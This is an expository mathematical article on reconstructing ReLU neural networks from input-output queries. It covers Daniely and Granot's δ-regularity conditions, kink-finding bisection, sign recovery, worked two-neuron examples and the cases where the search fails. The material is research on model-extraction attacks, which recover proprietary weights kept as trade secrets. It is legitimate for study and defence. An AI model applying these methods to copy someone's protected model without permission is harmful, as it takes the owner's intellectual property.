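# General-position and δ-regularity assumptions in theorems on extracting ReLU networks from queries

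## How queries reveal the neurons of a ReLU network

Model extraction is the reconstruction of a machine-learning model by someone who can only send it inputs and read its outputs. For neural networks built from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function φ(z) = max(z, 0), some procedures can in principle use a modest number of queries to construct a network whose output equals the original's on every input. The theorems behind these procedures assume that the weights are in "general position", which means that certain exact coincidences among them do not occur. An efficient procedure also needs the network to be at least some margin, usually written δ, away from the nearest coincidence. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) lists such conditions for networks with one and two hidden layers, and defines a network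 as δ-regular if it meets all of them with margin δ.

Extraction matters in practice because companies often sell access to a model while keeping its weights as a trade secret. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) compares extracting the weights to breaking a cipher, where the weights correspond to the key and the queries to plaintexts chosen by the attacker.

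### The network and its kinks

A one-hidden-layer ReLU network takes an input x, a list of d real numbers, and returns a single number:

N(x) = Σ u_j φ(⟨w_j, x⟩ + b_j)

Each term of the sum is a neuron. Neuron j computes a weighted sum ⟨w_j, x⟩ of the inputs, adds a bias b_j, applies φ, and multiplies the result by an output weight u_j. (Daniely and Granot count the output as a layer too, so they call this a depth-two network.) The extractor doesn't know any of the weights or biases, and in Daniely and Granot's setting it doesn't know the number of neurons either. In each query, the extractor chooses any input x and receives the exact value of N(x). *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) also lets the extractor ask for the gradient of N, while Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov assume that the extractor knows the number and width of the layers.

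The function φ is zero for negative inputs and the identity for positive ones. Neuron j is active when its input, ⟨w_j, x⟩ + b_j, is positive. On any set of inputs x where the same neurons are active, N is affine, because it equals the sum of u_j(⟨w_j, x⟩ + b_j) over those neurons. Neuron j switches between active and inactive at its neuron hyperplane, the set where ⟨w_j, x⟩ + b_j = 0, which is a line if x has two coordinates and a plane if it has three. The neuron hyperplanes cut the input space into cells. N is affine inside each cell, and its slope changes from one cell to the next. A critical point is an input with no neighbourhood on which N is affine. In a one-hidden-layer network, every critical point lies on a neuron hyperplane.

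A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to follow the whole method:

N(x) = 2φ(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + φ(−x₁ + 2x₂ + 3)

Neuron 1 has the hyperplane x₁ + x₂ = 1, and neuron 2 has the hyperplane x₁ − 2x₂ = 3. Along the first coordinate axis, where x = (t, 0), the network behaves as follows.

| Stretch of the axis | Active neurons | N around that stretch | Slope along the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
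| t < 1 | 2 | −x₁ + 2x₂ + 3 | −1 |
| 1 < t < 3 | 1 and 2 | x₁ + 4x₂ + 1 | 1 |
| t > 3 | 1 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 | 2 |

There is a fourth cell, where both neurons are inactive and N is zero, but the axis does not pass through it.

### From a kink to a neuron

The extractor starts by looking for changes of slope along a line. Two queries close together give the slope at a point, and if the slopes at the two ends of an interval differ, the interval contains a critical point. Repeatedly halving the interval narrows down the critical point's position. Because the graph is a straight line on either side of the point, the extractor can stop halving early and find the exact position by intersecting the two lines. In the example, slopes measured at t = 0 and t = 2 give the lines 3 − t and t + 1, which meet at t = 1.

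Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, added a check that an interval holds only one kink. Suppose the extractor measures at t = 0 and t = 4 instead. The lines are now 3 − t and 2t − 2, which meet at t = 5/3, where both equal 4/3. A query at that point returns 8/3, so the interval holds more than one kink, and the extractor splits the interval.

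With a critical point in hand, the extractor steps a little to each side of it and measures the full affine function there. This takes d + 1 queries per side: one at a base point and one more for a small step along each coordinate. Differences between outputs usually only approximate a gradient, but here they equal it, as long as all d + 1 points lie in the same cell, because N is affine throughout the cell. Then comes the subtraction. Every neuron except the one that switched is in the same state on both sides, so its contribution cancels, and what remains is

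(function on one side) − (function on the other side) = ±u_j(⟨w_j, x⟩ + b_j).

At t = 1 the example gives (x₁ + 4x₂ + 1) − (−x₁ + 2x₂ + 3) = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, which is neuron 1 multiplied by its output weight of 2. At t = 3 it gives (2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) − (x₁ + 4x₂ + 1) = x₁ − 2x₂ − 3, which is neuron 2 with every sign reversed.

Later papers call the result of the subtraction a signature. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a signature as a neuron's weights and bias multiplied by one unknown common factor. The size of that factor does not matter, but its sign sometimes does.

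### What no query can settle

Extraction can mean functional recovery, which is finding some network with the same output as the original on every input, or parameter recovery, which is finding the original weights. Queries cannot determine the original weights exactly, because different weights can compute the same function. Reordering the neurons leaves the function unchanged, and so does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by some c > 0 and dividing its output weight by c, since φ(cz) = cφ(z). The term 2φ(x₁ + x₂ − 1) in the example is the same function as φ(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2), so queries cannot reveal which of them the model's owner has stored.

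For this reason, parameter recovery always means recovery up to reordering and positive rescaling. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) treats all weight settings connected by these two operations as a single object and examines when the function determines that object. The function does not always determine it. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), Rolnick and Kording point out that some networks have further symmetries, and that such networks fill a set of positive volume, so they are not all rare exceptions. A dead neuron, which never contributes to the output, is a simple source of ambiguity. An extractor who reproduces the function without it achieves functional recovery but misses part of the original network.

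Rescaling by a negative number is not a symmetry, because the neurons φ(z) and φ(−z) are active on opposite sides of the same hyperplane and in general one cannot replace the other. The factor in a signature is therefore harmless if it is positive, but a negative factor makes the recovered neuron active on the wrong side.

### The missing sign

Measurements near the hyperplane cannot determine the sign of (w, b), that is, whether the neuron computes φ(z) or φ(−z). As z = ⟨w, x⟩ + b increases through 0, the gradient of φ(z) goes from 0 to w, and the gradient of φ(−z) goes from −w to 0. Both change by w, so the kinks look identical. The measurements do determine the sign of the output weight u_j, which is positive if the slope increases at the kink, making the graph locally convex, and negative if the slope decreases.

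To find the missing signs, Milli and colleagues assume that the rows w_1, …, w_h are linearly independent, so the number of neurons h can be at most the input dimension d. Their networks have no biases, so replacing x by −x flips every neuron's state. They pick h inputs within one cell, query N at those inputs and at their negatives, and obtain 2h linear equations for the unknown signs. Independence lets them choose the inputs so that the system has exactly one solution. If the rows are dependent, the matrix of equations loses rank and the method fails.

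When the rows are independent, there is also a more direct test of a neuron's sign, which Carlini and colleagues use when the hidden layer is no wider than the input. Independence guarantees a direction that changes the input of one neuron and leaves the inputs of the others unchanged. For neuron 2 of the example, this direction is (−1, 1), which keeps x₁ + x₂ constant. At the critical point (3, 0), N = 4. A step to (2, 1) gives N = 7, and a step the opposite way, to (4, −1), gives N = 4 again. The neuron is therefore active on the side of (2, 1), so the correct version is −x₁ + 2x₂ + 3 rather than its negative.

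If a third neuron is added in the plane, with a row parallel to neither of the others, the test no longer works, because only the zero vector leaves two of the three inputs unchanged. In the general case, Carlini and colleagues instead try combinations of signs, which takes few additional queries but computation that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Daniely and Granot avoid the search with an identity that holds for every real z:

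φ(z) − φ(−z) = z

If z is positive, the left side is z − 0. If z is negative, it is 0 − (−z), which is again z. A neuron with the wrong sign therefore differs from the right one by an affine function and nothing else. In the example the extractor has found φ(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) and φ(x₁ − 2x₂ − 3), the latter with the wrong sign. Subtracting both from N leaves

φ(−x₁ + 2x₂ + 3) − φ(x₁ − 2x₂ − 3) = −x₁ + 2x₂ + 3,

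an affine function that three more queries determine completely. Adding it to the two neurons gives a formula that agrees with N everywhere. If many signs are wrong the leftovers add up, but a sum of affine functions is affine, and the cost stays at d + 1 queries. An extractor who wants a network with no separate affine term can apply the identity once more and write that term as two extra neurons.

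This works in the last hidden layer because only a weighted sum follows it, so the leftover passes to the output unchanged. In an earlier layer, later neurons apply φ to the leftover, so it can no longer be collected into one affine term at the end, and the extractor needs the signs.

The price is that the result is functional recovery only. That is sometimes all there is to be had. Take three neurons in the plane without biases, whose rows are necessarily dependent:

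φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + φ(−x₁ − x₂) = φ(−x₁) + φ(−x₂) + φ(x₁ + x₂)

By the identity, the two sides differ by x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ + x₂), which is zero. Reversing all three signs therefore leaves the function unchanged, so an extractor could not determine the signs even with unlimited queries. Such a cancellation requires exact relations among the weights. Without such a cancellation, the function determines the signs in principle, and the only difficulty is the work needed to find them.

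Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, trace the extraction problem back to Baum in 1991. In 2018, Milli and colleagues gave the algorithm for independent rows, which mainly queries gradients but has a version that needs only outputs. Jagielski and colleagues made it work on trained networks with one hidden layer, and Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the approach to deeper ones. In 2021, Daniely and Granot proved that the function can be recovered exactly in polynomial time for one hidden layer of any width, provided the network is δ-regular. The same year, Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, dropped the conditions on the weights but recovered the function only approximately.

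### Measure zero, and why a margin is still necessary

Efficient extraction requires some assumption about the network. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks of width 3k whose output is non-zero on at most a fraction p^(−k) of the allowed inputs, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can take. Finding such an input by queries alone takes on the order of p^k attempts.

Papers that make general-position assumptions usually remark that these exclude only "a set of measure zero". A set of weights has measure zero if it occupies no volume in the space of all weight settings, just as a line occupies no area in a plane. The two neurons in the example have six incoming weights and biases in total. For the neurons to share a hyperplane, the three numbers of one must be a multiple of the three numbers of the other. This leaves four free choices instead of six, namely one neuron's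 three numbers and the multiple, so the settings with a shared hyperplane form a four-dimensional surface in a six-dimensional space. A random draw of all six numbers from a distribution with a density lands on this surface with probability zero. Daniely and Granot state as a lemma that the networks that are not δ-regular for any positive δ also form a set of measure zero.

The lemma concerns random draws, but training only begins with one. The lemma also does not establish how close a typical network comes to the forbidden set. For example, a condition that requires some weight to be non-zero excludes only a single value. But if the weight is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, it lies within δ of zero with probability δ, which is positive for any δ an algorithm might use.

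An algorithm is sensitive to such near misses because it takes steps of finite size. When it measures around a critical point, a step has to be long enough to cross that point's hyperplane and short enough to cross no other. Carlini and colleagues assume that at the critical point every other neuron's input is more than some δ away from zero, and they keep the step below δ divided by the sum of the absolute values of the first-layer weights. If the kinks in the example were at t = 1 and t = 1.000001 instead of 1 and 3, a step of 0.001 would cross both, and the subtraction would give the sum of two neurons' changes instead of the change from one.

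Milli and colleagues also need the kinks along their search line to be far enough apart, and they bound the probability that two are too close. Suppose two rows have length one and an inner product of absolute value at most 1 − c, so that c is small when the rows are nearly parallel. On a line chosen at random from a Gaussian distribution, their kinks fall within ε of each other with probability at most 3^(4/3)·(ε/c)^(2/3). Nearly parallel neurons therefore require a finer search. In exact arithmetic, halving ε adds only one round of binary search per kink, so the number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. Daniely and Granot's query count depends on 1/δ in the same way. But real systems return a limited number of digits, and Daniely and Granot acknowledge that rounding may spoil the reconstruction, especially when δ is very small.

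## The δ-regularity conditions and the theorem that uses them

Each step of the kink-by-kink method can fail on an awkwardly arranged network. For instance, two kinks may lie too close together, or a neuron's hyperplane may never cross the line the extractor searches. Daniely and Granot rule out such failures with Definition 1, which lists the conditions a δ-regular network must meet.

### The theorems for one hidden layer

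Theorem 1 concerns a δ-regular network with d inputs and d₁ neurons. An extractor who knows δ, but neither the weights nor d₁, can find numbers that satisfy

N(x) = ⟨w′₀, x⟩ + b′₀ + Σ u′_j φ(⟨w′_j, x⟩ + b′_j)

for every input x. The affine term in front collects the leftovers from neurons with the wrong sign. The extractor needs on the order of d₁ log(1/δ) + d₁d queries. The first term is the cost of finding the kinks, and the second is the cost of measuring a hyperplane at each of them.

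The margin δ has little effect on the total number of queries. With 784 inputs, 100 neurons and δ = 10⁻⁶, the search halves an interval 41 times per kink, using two queries each time, or 8,200 queries for all the kinks. Measuring the affine function on both sides of every kink takes another 157,000. Reducing δ to 10⁻¹² would roughly double the 8,200 and leave the 157,000 unchanged.

Theorem 2 covers an extractor who may only query inputs without negative coordinates. Daniely and Granot need this case for two hidden layers (their Theorem 3), because the second hidden layer receives outputs of φ, which are never negative. The extractor can search only the positive half of each axis, and a neuron's hyperplane may cross some of these half-axes and miss others, so the search has to cover all d of them and takes on the order of d·d₁·log(1/δ) queries. If the hyperplane misses all of them, the neuron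 never changes state on the permitted inputs and acts as an affine function there, so the extractor can fold it into the affine term. For the hyperplane measurements, the theorem's statement adds a term of d₁d, while the description of the algorithm has d²d₁, which is the count if the extractor measures a neuron again on every axis where it appears.

### The conditions one by one

For a network with one hidden layer, Definition 1 amounts to the following requirements. Here e_i is the unit vector along the i-th axis.

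- On every axis, the one-dimensional function t ↦ N(te_i) is δ-nice, a property with four parts.
- Every critical point on an axis is δ-non-degenerate and belongs to a single neuron. No other critical hyperplane comes within δ of it.
- Every critical hyperplane is δ-general, so each coordinate of its unit normal is at least δ in absolute value.
- Any two critical hyperplanes are at a "distance" of at least δ from each other.

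A one-dimensional piecewise linear function is δ-nice if it meets these four conditions:

1. All its kinks lie between −1/δ and 1/δ, and none lies within δ of zero.
2. Each of its pieces is at least δ long.
3. No two pieces have the same affine function.
4. No kink lies within δ² of a point on the search grid. The grid consists of all whole multiples of 2^(−k)/δ, where k is log₂(2/δ²) rounded up.

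Daniely and Granot use "angle" and "distance" in unusual senses. They describe a hyperplane as δ-general if its "angle" with every axis is at least δ, where the angle is |⟨e_i, n⟩|, the absolute inner product of the axis direction e_i with the unit normal n. This is the sine of the geometric angle between the axis and the hyperplane. The condition therefore fails for every δ > 0 if any neuron has a weight of exactly zero on any input. The "distance" between two hyperplanes with unit normals n₁ and n₂ is √(1 − ⟨n₁, n₂⟩²), the sine of the angle between the normals, so it is zero for parallel hyperplanes however far apart they are.

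For networks with two hidden layers, Definition 1 adds conditions, including that the whole list also holds for the sub-network formed by the top two layers.

### Where each condition enters

For one hidden layer, Daniely and Granot build the reconstruction from five short algorithms (1 to 4 and 6). Algorithm 1 finds the leftmost kink on an axis. It starts with the interval from −1/δ to 1/δ and measures the affine function at the left end and just to the left of the midpoint. If the two functions agree, the midpoint still lies on the leftmost piece and becomes the new left end; otherwise it becomes the new right end. Once the interval is at most δ long, the extractor intersects the affine functions at its two ends to find the exact position of the kink.

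All four parts of δ-niceness serve this search. Every kink must lie inside the starting interval because the search would miss any outside it. The minimum piece length guarantees that the right end finally lies on the piece next to the leftmost one. The ban on repeated affine functions makes the midpoint comparison reliable, because agreement with the leftmost function then means that the midpoint lies on the leftmost piece. The grid condition keeps kinks away from the midpoints, which are all grid points. The extractor measures the slope at a midpoint by taking a small finite step, and if a kink lay inside that step, the measured slope would belong to neither piece.

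To find the next kink, the extractor calls Algorithm 1 again with the previous kink, a, as a left limit. The printed pseudocode starts this call at −1/δ too, so it would return the same kink. Comparing each midpoint beyond a with the affine function just to the right of a fixes this.

No algorithm could do without some limit on how short a piece may be. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, prove that for any finite set of queries on the interval from 0 to 1, two different ReLU networks with three hidden neurons each give identical answers to all of them. Their proof uses "hat" functions such as

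φ(t − a) − 2φ(t − a − h) + φ(t − a − 2h),

which rises from zero at a, returns to zero at a + 2h and is zero everywhere else. A narrow enough hat fits into a gap between the queries. Sarangi and colleagues fix the queries in advance, but choosing them one at a time doesn't help here. As long as every answer is zero, a deterministic extractor continues exactly as it would with the zero function, so its list of queries is in effect fixed as well. The difficulty is specific to functions with kinks. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, Sarangi and colleagues show that almost any 2q + 1 queries determine the function of a network with q parameters.

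If every piece is at least δ long, a hat is at least 2δ wide, and a scan in steps of δ will hit it. Scanning the whole interval this way takes about 2/δ² steps, or 20,000 for δ = 0.01. Binary search needs only 15 rounds per kink, but it would miss the hat if the first midpoint lay to the right of it, because the function is zero on both sides of it. The minimum length makes a finite search possible, and the ban on repeated functions allows the faster binary search to work reliably.

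Algorithm 2 measures the affine function at a point in the usual way, using d + 1 queries with steps of length ε. The result is correct if N is affine within ε of the point. Algorithm 3 finds the hyperplane through a kink x by running Algorithm 2 with ε = δ²/4 at the two points x ± (δ/2)e_i and subtracting one result from the other.

The sizes of these steps follow from the conditions. Let n be the unit normal of the hyperplane through x. A step of δ/2 along the axis changes the distance to the hyperplane by

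(δ/2)·|⟨e_i, n⟩| = (δ/2)·|n_i| ≥ δ²/2,

since the hyperplane is δ-general. A ball of radius δ²/4 around the new point therefore stays entirely on one side of it. Every point of the ball is also less than δ from x, because δ/2 + δ²/4 is below δ for any δ under 2, and no other critical hyperplane comes that close to a δ-non-degenerate point. So N is affine on the ball, as Algorithm 2 requires. If n_i were much smaller than δ, the extractor would walk almost parallel to the hyperplane, and the small steps of Algorithm 2 might cross it.

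Daniely and Granot first rescale every neuron to an output weight of +1 or −1, so only the sign of that weight has to be found. Algorithm 4 finds it by checking whether N is convex or concave near the kink. This works because no other neuron switches close to a δ-non-degenerate kink.

Algorithm 6 finds all kinks on the first axis with Algorithm 1, recovers a neuron at each with Algorithms 3 and 4, subtracts the recovered neurons from N, and measures the affine remainder. Searching the first axis is enough because a δ-general hyperplane cannot be parallel to it and so crosses it exactly once.

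For networks with two hidden layers, the extractor uses Algorithm 5, which tests whether a given point is critical, to distinguish the hyperplanes of first-layer neurons from those of second-layer neurons. It doesn't use this algorithm for networks with one hidden layer. The same test requires the condition on the "distance" between hyperplanes, because the extractor moves to a random point inside one hyperplane and that point must be away from the others. The quantity √(1 − ⟨n₁, n₂⟩²) is the length of the projection of n₂ onto the first hyperplane, and it measures how much a random move inside that hyperplane changes the distance to the other.

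### A regular network worked by hand

The network

N(x, y) = φ(x + 2y − 2) − φ(2x − y + 2)

has two inputs and two neurons. Its neuron hyperplanes are the lines x + 2y = 2 and 2x − y = −2, which cross the x-axis at x = 2 and x = −1 and the y-axis at y = 1 and y = 2. On the x-axis the function has three pieces.

| Stretch of the x-axis | Active neurons | N around that stretch |
|---|---|---|
| x < −1 | none | 0 |
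| −1 < x < 2 | 2 | −2x + y − 2 |
| x > 2 | 1 and 2 | −x + 3y − 4 |

With δ = 0.01, Algorithm 1 starts with the interval from −100 to 100. At the first midpoint, x = 0, the function along the axis is −2x − 2 rather than the zero function, so the search continues to the left. After 15 rounds, the interval around the kink is about 0.006 long. The functions at its ends are 0 and −2x − 2, which agree at the kink, x = −1. The second call compares midpoints with −2x − 2, finds −x − 4 on the next piece, and gives x = 2.

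Algorithm 3 now measures the two-dimensional functions 0.005 to each side of the kinks. At (2, 0), the function on the right minus the function on the left is

(−x + 3y − 4) − (−2x + y − 2) = x + 2y − 2.

The slope along the axis rises from −2 to −1, so N is convex there and the output weight is +1. This gives φ(x + 2y − 2), which is the first neuron.

The same subtraction at (−1, 0) gives (−2x + y − 2) − 0 = −2x + y − 2. The slope falls from 0 to −2, so the output weight is −1 and the recovered neuron is −φ(−2x + y − 2). Its output weight is right, but the function inside φ has the wrong sign. Subtracting both recovered neurons from N and querying at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives −2, −4 and −1. The affine function with these values is −2x + y − 2, and the result is

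N(x, y) = φ(x + 2y − 2) − φ(−2x + y − 2) + (−2x + y − 2).

For example, at (0, 3) the original network outputs 4 − 0 = 4 and the reconstruction outputs 4 − 1 + 1 = 4.

Under the restriction of Theorem 2, the extractor could not find the kink at x = −1, and it would find only the first neuron by searching the positive x-axis. It would find the second neuron on the y-axis, at y = 2.

The next table shows whether the network satisfies Definition 1 for two values of δ. The unit normals of the two lines are (1, 2)/√5 and (2, −1)/√5.

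| Condition | Value in this network | Required for δ = 0.01 | Required for δ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of the kinks | −1 and 2 on the x-axis, 1 and 2 on the y-axis | within ±100, outside ±0.01 | within ±4, outside ±0.25 |
| Shortest piece | 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Repeated affine functions on an axis | none | none | none |
| Smallest distance from an axis kink to the other line | 0.447 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
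| Smallest coordinate of a normal | 0.447 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| "Distance" between the lines | 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Smallest gap between a kink and a grid point | 0.00098 for δ = 0.01, 0 for δ = 1/4 | 0.0001 | 0.0625 |

The network is 0.01-regular. It fails to be 1/4-regular only because its four kinks are whole numbers and so lie on the grid, which for δ = 1/4 consists of the multiples of 1/8.

### Conditions stricter than the method needs

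The function N fails the condition with δ = 1/4 only because of where the search interval begins, not because N is hard to extract. If the extractor shifts the interval by 1/16, every kink lies halfway between two grid points, at the required distance of 1/16. Even without the shift, the search would succeed here, because a slope measurement that steps to one side of a kink still returns the function on that side. The condition is meant to exclude kinks that lie slightly off the grid, inside the step.

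The grid condition is severe for large δ. Each grid point has a forbidden band of width 2δ² around it, and neighbouring grid points are at most δ/2 apart. At δ = 1/4 the bands cover the whole axis except for the points exactly halfway between grid points. At δ = 0.01 they cover about 6.6 per cent of the axis.

The "distance" condition also excludes networks that Algorithm 6 handles without trouble. Consider

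φ(x + 2y − 2) + φ(x + 2y − 7).

The two neuron hyperplanes are parallel, so their "distance" is zero and the network is not δ-regular for any δ. But its kinks on the x-axis, at 2 and 7, are well apart, and the network equals 0, x − 2 and 2x − 9 on the three resulting pieces. The extractor finds both kinks and recovers a neuron at each.

Other parts of the list are redundant for Theorem 1. Two neighbouring kinks on an axis lie on different hyperplanes, and the gap between them is at least the distance from one kink to the other's hyperplane. So if every kink is δ-non-degenerate, each piece is at least δ long. Algorithm 6 searches only the first axis, so it does not use the conditions on the other axes. A network that fails Definition 1 may therefore still be extractable, even by Algorithm 6.

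In one respect, Definition 1 is weaker than what geometers usually mean by general position. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) discusses the usual notion, which does not allow three lines in the plane to pass through one point. Definition 1 allows this if the point is not too close to a kink on an axis. For example, adding the neuron φ(x + y − 0.8) to the worked example produces three lines through (−0.4, 1.2), but the network is still 0.01-regular. The intersection does not affect the extraction, which never queries near that point. Both notions rule out setting all the biases to zero, since every hyperplane would then pass through the origin. Definition 1 also rules out a single zero bias, because it would put a kink at zero on every axis.

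### The 2021 list and newer theorems

The list became longer as Daniely and Granot spelled out the steps of the algorithm. The first version of their paper, from 2021, has only two general-position conditions for one hidden layer:

- Every critical point on an axis is δ-non-degenerate and corresponds to a single neuron.
- On each axis, no two pieces of the function are the same affine function.

The first version also assumes bounds on the kinks' positions and the length of the pieces, but only for the search routine. It has no grid condition because the routine compares functions "in the left proximity" of a midpoint without fixing the step size. To find a hyperplane, the extractor steps away from the kink in a random direction, whereas the later Algorithm 3 steps along an axis. A random direction is unlikely to be nearly parallel to the hyperplane, so the first version does not need δ-general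 hyperplanes here.

The extractor searches the axes one after another and subtracts each neuron from N as soon as it is known. A neuron whose hyperplane is parallel to one axis can still be found on another, so the method tolerates some zero weights that Definition 1 forbids. This takes about d times as many searches. The theorem in that version guarantees only polynomial time and queries, although the text derives a count of order d·d₁·log(1/δ). Daniely and Granot still describe the assumptions as mild in the abstract of their ICLR 2023 paper.

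Two more recent results replace parts of the list. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, extract a one-layer Transformer in which a ReLU network without biases processes the output of an attention layer. They shift their search grid by a random amount, so with probability one no critical point lies on it. If the extractor knows the number of critical points, this search needs no δ, but the number of queries then depends on the particular network and cannot be bounded in advance.

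Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, goes further and drops every condition tied to the axes. The theorem covers sums of the form

f(x) = Σ σ_i(⟨v_i, x⟩),

where each v_i is a unit vector and each σ_i is an unknown function of one variable whose slope has a known bound L. A ReLU neuron with a bias fits this form, apart from a constant that one query at the origin determines. The only condition on the positions of the v_i is that the sine of the angle between any two of them is at least γ. That is the same quantity as Daniely and Granot's "distance", but parallel neurons no longer cause a problem, since the extractor can treat them as a single function σ_i with several kinks.

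Liu's algorithm uses the Fourier transform of f instead of looking for kinks. When f is suitably damped at large distances, its Fourier transform concentrates around the lines through the origin in the directions v_i. The extractor estimates how much of the transform lies in a region, discards regions with very little, and divides up the rest until only narrow neighbourhoods of the directions remain. This works even if every answer contains a small error.

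However, the recovered function only approximates f, to within a chosen ε′ on a ball of chosen radius R. The extractor learns a direction v_i, up to sign, only if σ_i differs from every affine function by at least ε′ somewhere between −R and R. The number of queries grows polynomially in 1/γ, 1/ε′ and R, whereas in Theorem 1 it grows only logarithmically in 1/δ. The angle condition is necessary for recovering the directions, because two neurons with almost the same direction can nearly cancel, but Liu notes that it may not be necessary for recovering the function alone.

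The restriction to a ball is unavoidable in Liu's setting because, even in one dimension, finitely many queries give no information about how an arbitrary function behaves far outside the region they cover. Daniely and Granot can guarantee equality on every input because the kinks' positions are bounded. Every neuron's hyperplane must cross the first axis between −1/δ and 1/δ, so once the extractor has searched that interval, no undiscovered neuron can lie further out.

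## When the search line misses a neuron or meets two at once

Algorithm 6 finds the neurons of a one-hidden-layer network by searching along a single line, the first coordinate axis. If a neuron causes no kink on that axis, or if two neurons cause one kink together, the algorithm returns a wrong function without warning. Definition 1 excludes such networks, but for most of them the same search would succeed along another line.

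### A hyperplane parallel to the axis

Consider the network

N(x, y) = φ(x + 2y − 2) + φ(y − 1).

The second neuron's hyperplane, y = 1, is parallel to the x-axis, so the neuron's input is −1 everywhere on the axis and it never becomes active there. The extractor finds the kink at x = 2, recovers φ(x + 2y − 2) and subtracts it from N. This leaves φ(y − 1), which Algorithm 6 treats as affine and measures at one random point. If that point has y < 1, the algorithm takes the remainder to be zero, and the final formula is too small by y − 1 wherever y > 1. If the point has y > 1, the algorithm takes the remainder to be y − 1, and the formula is wrong wherever y < 1.

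A few spot checks may miss the error because the formula is right on an entire half-plane. If the hyperplane were y = 10 and the extractor drew test inputs from a standard Gaussian, almost none would land above it, where the formula is wrong.

A slightly tilted hyperplane does cross the axis, but far from the origin. The hyperplane of φ(0.001x + y − 1) crosses the x-axis at x = 1000. Since Definition 1 requires every kink to lie between −1/δ and 1/δ, δ must be below 0.001. The condition that the hyperplane be δ-general gives almost the same limit, because the first coordinate of the unit normal is just under 0.001. An extractor who assumes δ = 0.01 searches only from −100 to 100 and misses the neuron, as if its hyperplane were parallel to the axis. With δ = 0.0009 the search finds the neuron and takes 22 halvings instead of 15. This adds few queries, but the steps for measuring the hyperplane,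 which have length δ²/4, shrink from 0.000025 to 0.0000002.

### Two hyperplanes at the same point of the axis

Now take

N(x, y) = φ(x + 2y − 2) + φ(x − y − 2).

On the x-axis, both neurons switch at x = 2. To the left, N is zero, and to the right it is the sum of the two neurons' inputs, 2x + y − 4. Subtracting the left expression from the right leaves that sum, so the extractor records a neuron φ(2x + y − 4) that does not exist.

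The false neuron agrees with N wherever the two real neurons are both active or both inactive, which includes the whole x-axis. It is too small wherever only one of them is active, in two wedges that meet at (2, 0) and together cover about 60 per cent of the plane. At (2, 3), for example, N is 6 and the false neuron gives 3.

The check that Jagielski and colleagues use for hidden kinks does not help here, because there is only one kink along the axis. The functions on its two sides, 0 and 2x − 4, meet at x = 2, and a query there returns 0 as predicted.

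A check away from the axis does work, because a neuron's hyperplane in a one-hidden-layer network normally consists entirely of critical points. The point (1, 2) lies on the supposed hyperplane 2x + y = 4, but for small ε the outputs at (1 − ε, 2), (1, 2) and (1 + ε, 2) are 3 − ε, 3 and 3 + ε. The slope does not change, so no neuron switches there. Daniely and Granot make this comparison in Algorithm 5, and it would be a useful safeguard for one hidden layer too, since it takes only three queries per neuron.

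The check needs a recovered neuron to work on, and sometimes there is none. If the second term has a minus sign,

N(x, y) = φ(x + 2y − 2) − φ(x − y − 2),

both terms equal φ(x − 2) on the x-axis and cancel. N is zero along the whole axis, so the extractor finds no kink and loses both neurons. The point (2, 0) is still critical, because the function in the plane changes from 0 on its left to 3y on its right.

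Milli and colleagues compare full gradients at the midpoints, which would reveal the change from (0, 0) to (0, 3). If the extractor can query only outputs, each gradient takes d + 1 queries, whereas the slope along the line takes two. Even with full gradients, the subtraction gives 3y, which again belongs to neither neuron. The extractor could detect the error because the supposed neuron's hyperplane, y = 0, is the search line itself, whereas the hyperplane of a real neuron that switches at one point of a line crosses that line.

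### Why bisection can skip a kink

Different slopes at the two ends of an interval reveal a critical point, as Carlini and colleagues note, but equal slopes prove nothing, because the function may have changed and then changed back. An example is the hat function with kinks at 1, 2 and 3,

g(t) = φ(t − 1) − 2φ(t − 2) + φ(t − 3).

Suppose the extractor searches from −8 to 8. At the first midpoint, t = 0, the function has the same value as at the left end, so the extractor discards the left half. At the next midpoint, t = 4, the function is again zero, so the extractor discards everything from 0 to 4, including all three kinks. The remaining midpoints are 6, 7, 7.5 and so on toward 8, and the search returns no critical points.

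The loss is harder to notice if other neurons lie further along the line. If we add φ(t − 5.2) to g, the search still discards the stretch from 0 to 4, then correctly finds the kink at 5.2. The extractor returns φ(t − 5.2), and nothing in the search results indicates that three neurons are missing.

Milli and colleagues assume that the extractor knows the number of neurons, h, and their algorithm runs the search exactly h times. Each time, it compares the midpoint with both ends of the interval, and if it finds no difference on either side, it stops and reports a failure. Daniely and Granot's extractor does not know h, so a search that finds nothing is the normal sign that the work is complete.

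In two dimensions, the same hat can appear on the x-axis even though the network is different on its two sides. An example is

N(x, y) = φ(x + y − 1) − 2φ(x + 2y − 2) + φ(x − y − 3).

For y = 0 this is g(x). But far to the right, where all three neurons are active, the terms add up to −4y, while far to the left N is zero. The functions −4y and 0 agree only on the x-axis.

### Searching along a random line

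The obvious remedy is to search a random line x₀ + tv, with the base point x₀ drawn from a Gaussian distribution and the direction v drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. Algorithm 6 can do this without changes. Let R be a rotation that takes the first coordinate axis to the direction v. As a function of z, N(x₀ + Rz) is a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with the same number of neurons, so the extractor can run the algorithm on it and convert the result back. Daniely and Granot mention that randomised queries could remove some of their assumptions, but they keep to the coordinate axes to make the proofs easier to read.

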